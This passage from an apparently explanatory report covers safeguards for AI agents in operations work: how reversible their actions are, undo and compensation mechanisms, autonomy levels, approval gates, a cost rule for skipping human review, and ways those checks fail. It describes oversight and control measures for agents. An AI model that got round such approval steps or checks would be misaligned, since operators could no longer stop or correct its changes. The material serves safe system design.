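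The assumption that only one agent makes changes is also hard to satisfy. Stratus keeps its own agents from interfering with one another, but an engineer or an autoscaler may still change something during a repair. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this situation. After an agent edited a file and someone else added to it, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. The database matched its state before the agent acted, so checking the restored state would not have revealed the loss.

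### Actions that can't be undone

Waghmare and Sufi say an action can be fully undone only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting data fails the first condition unless someone has kept a copy. Sending a message fails the third once someone has read it, even if the message is later deleted.

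Researchers sorted 536 tools for AI agents by how well their effects can be undone. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115, or 57%, in the least reversible class. Most of these tools were not made for SRE, and the labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, only half matched the reviewer's ratings. In most of the other cases, the reviewer rated the action harder to undo than the draft had. An operator who relies on such labels could therefore let an agent do things that turn out to be permanent.

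Some otherwise permanent actions can be undone if the system prepares for it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, every tool that changes something has one part that saves what undo will need, one that makes the change and one that reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of the database's structure and contents. Emails and payments cannot be reversed, so the system holds them back until the agents ahead in the order have finished.

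For other actions, the best available remedy is a second action that compensates for the first. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud machine and then fails a check. Restoring local files does not cancel the machine, so someone has to do that separately, and the company still pays for the time it ran. The paper's undo system added 1.8 seconds to each operation, which is little compared with most waits for approval.

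Few agents have such mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it examined and that rollback of external effects was even rarer.

An operator can also require human approval only for permanent actions. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may isolate an email or end a user's session by itself but needs a person's authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. The agent attaches a script for reversing each action to the incident ticket. It also tests each action in a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server. Even its reversible actions can do lasting harm, since a user whose session it ends can log in again but may have lost unsaved work.

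An action can become easier or harder to undo during an incident, as happened after GitHub's databases moved to the West Coast. An agent would need to check how reversible an action is at the time, not just look up its type.

### Autonomy levels and the assurance contract

In their survey, Bilal and colleagues combine these safeguards into one scheme. They define an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it has for reading and for making changes, and by the checks it can't bypass. The same language model can therefore work at any level, depending on how the operator sets it up.

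| Level | What the agent may do | Main safeguards | Systems in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summarize | Sources for its statements, limits on queries | 1 |
| Analyst | Run queries and diagnose failures | Evidence for each conclusion, rules for when to stop | 7 |
| Planner-executor | Propose changes and make limited ones | Independent checks, staged changes, rollback | 5 |
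| Closed-loop controller | Detect and repair failures continuously | Very narrow set of actions, constant monitoring, automatic rollback | 0 |

For each level, they propose an "assurance contract" with five parts: the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect, the checks it must pass, the procedure for introducing, undoing and recording changes, and the budgets. For the online shop, a contract might let an agent roll back any release from the past hour. The agent would have to show that the slowdown began after the release and affected only the updated machines. A separate program would check that the old version could still read the database. The agent would roll back one copy first and get only one attempt.

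The evidence is thinner for agents with more authority. Five of the seven analyst agents worked with production systems or incidents. Of the five planner-executors, only one drew on an operational case, and none had an independently tested rollback mechanism. Only 28 of the survey's 185 sources directly evaluate language models or agents on operational work. The rest cover older automation, other fields and official standards. They can support a safeguard's design but don't show that it works with an AI agent.

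The contract is a proposal, and the survey reports no test of whether companies that follow it have fewer accidents. Its main practical use so far is to reveal gaps, such as when an operator can't say what would undo an agent's change or who would notice that it had failed.

For network changes, Bilal and colleagues also suggest setting the level of autonomy change by change, with a risk score:

risk = a × reach + b × novelty + c × (1 − test coverage)

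Reach is how much of the system the change could affect, novelty is how far it differs from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is how well existing tests exercise the parts it touches. The operator chooses the weights a, b and c. An agent might then make a routine, well-tested change on its own but need approval for an unfamiliar one. Even a change with a low score must pass all the fixed checks.

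### When skipping review pays

An operator can compare the cost of waiting for a reviewer with the harm that the reviewer prevents. Skipping review pays when

cost of waiting > chance of a wrong action × share of wrong actions caught × harm of a wrong action

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the rule, waiting for approval costs $10,000 in lost sales, and the agent is wrong 10% of the time.

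| Situation | Harm of a wrong action | Share that reviewers catch | Harm prevented per action | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | $500,000 | 60% | $30,000 | Yes |
| Undo limits the harm | $50,000 | 60% | $3,000 | No |
| No undo, inattentive reviewers | $500,000 | 13.6% | $6,800 | No |
| Undo usually works but rarely fails badly | $249,500 on average | 60% | $14,970 | Yes |

In the first case, review saves $30,000 for each $10,000 spent on waiting. With undo, review saves only $3,000, so the operator does better without review. The third case uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. Review again costs more than it saves, but the agent is as dangerous as in the first case, so the operator would do better to improve the review or add undo than to remove the approval step alone.

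In the last case, a rare catastrophe reverses the result. Undo limits the harm to $50,000 in 99 of 100 wrong actions, but the remaining one destroys data worth $20 million. An operator who had seen only a few dozen wrong actions might not have seen the expensive one, and would then estimate the average harm at $50,000. Even a correct average may be a poor guide for a company that could not survive a $20 million loss.

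The rule also treats each action separately, although the errors of an agent and its reviewers can be correlated. If an agent makes the same mistake on every server in one afternoon, the total harm can be much greater than the sum of the harm each mistake would cause alone, because no healthy servers remain to take over.

The calculation also leaves out good repairs that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers reject 5% of good repairs, and each rejection prolongs an outage at a cost of $100,000, the average cost of review rises by $4,500. In the last case, review would then cost $14,500 and prevent $14,970 of harm, a net benefit of only $470.

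Whether an action needs human review depends on the harm it could do and the harm of waiting, so the answer can differ between actions of the same agent. Restarting one of many copies of a service during a busy hour may not be worth a review, but deleting old data at night almost certainly is.

### When the safeguards fail

These safeguards are also automated and can fail like the systems they protect. Bilal and colleagues note that even a correct check guarantees only the properties it models. It can approve a harmful change because its information is out of date, as happened with Amazon's DNS Enactor. The check may also contain a bug, or the tool that carries out the change may do something the check did not approve.

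A check can also stop working during an outage, when the agent needs it. In Podala Narasimha's example, the cluster rejects a request if it can't evaluate the rules. This is safer against an attacker, but a faulty rule could then block every repair the agent attempts. If the cluster accepted such requests, the same fault would remove the protection without anyone noticing.

Undo and retries depend on knowing what has already happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on commands that succeeded but whose confirmation was lost. In its main study, with two small open models, the agents completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise solve. Agents that repeated the command caused a duplicate effect, such as charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials.

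One remedy is to give each command a unique key, so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat and ignore it. This eliminated duplicates in the three of the 12 test tasks where the receiving system supported such keys, but didn't help where the system ignored the keys. Many Kubernetes commands avoid the problem because they specify a result. Setting a service to three copies twice still gives three copies, while running a command to add three copies twice would add six.

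Safeguards can also form the kind of loop that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe. For example, an agent might keep adding servers to relieve an overload while a monitor keeps removing them. ARBITER reduces this risk among its own actions by limiting simultaneous interventions, but it doesn't control other programs.

Operators can test safeguards the way researchers test agents, by causing failures on purpose. Bilal and colleagues recommend measuring how often rollback starts after a harmful change, how often it starts after a harmless one, how often it finishes, and how long the service takes to recover. An undo mechanism that has worked only under normal conditions may fail in a real outage, when the database that holds the earlier state could also be down.
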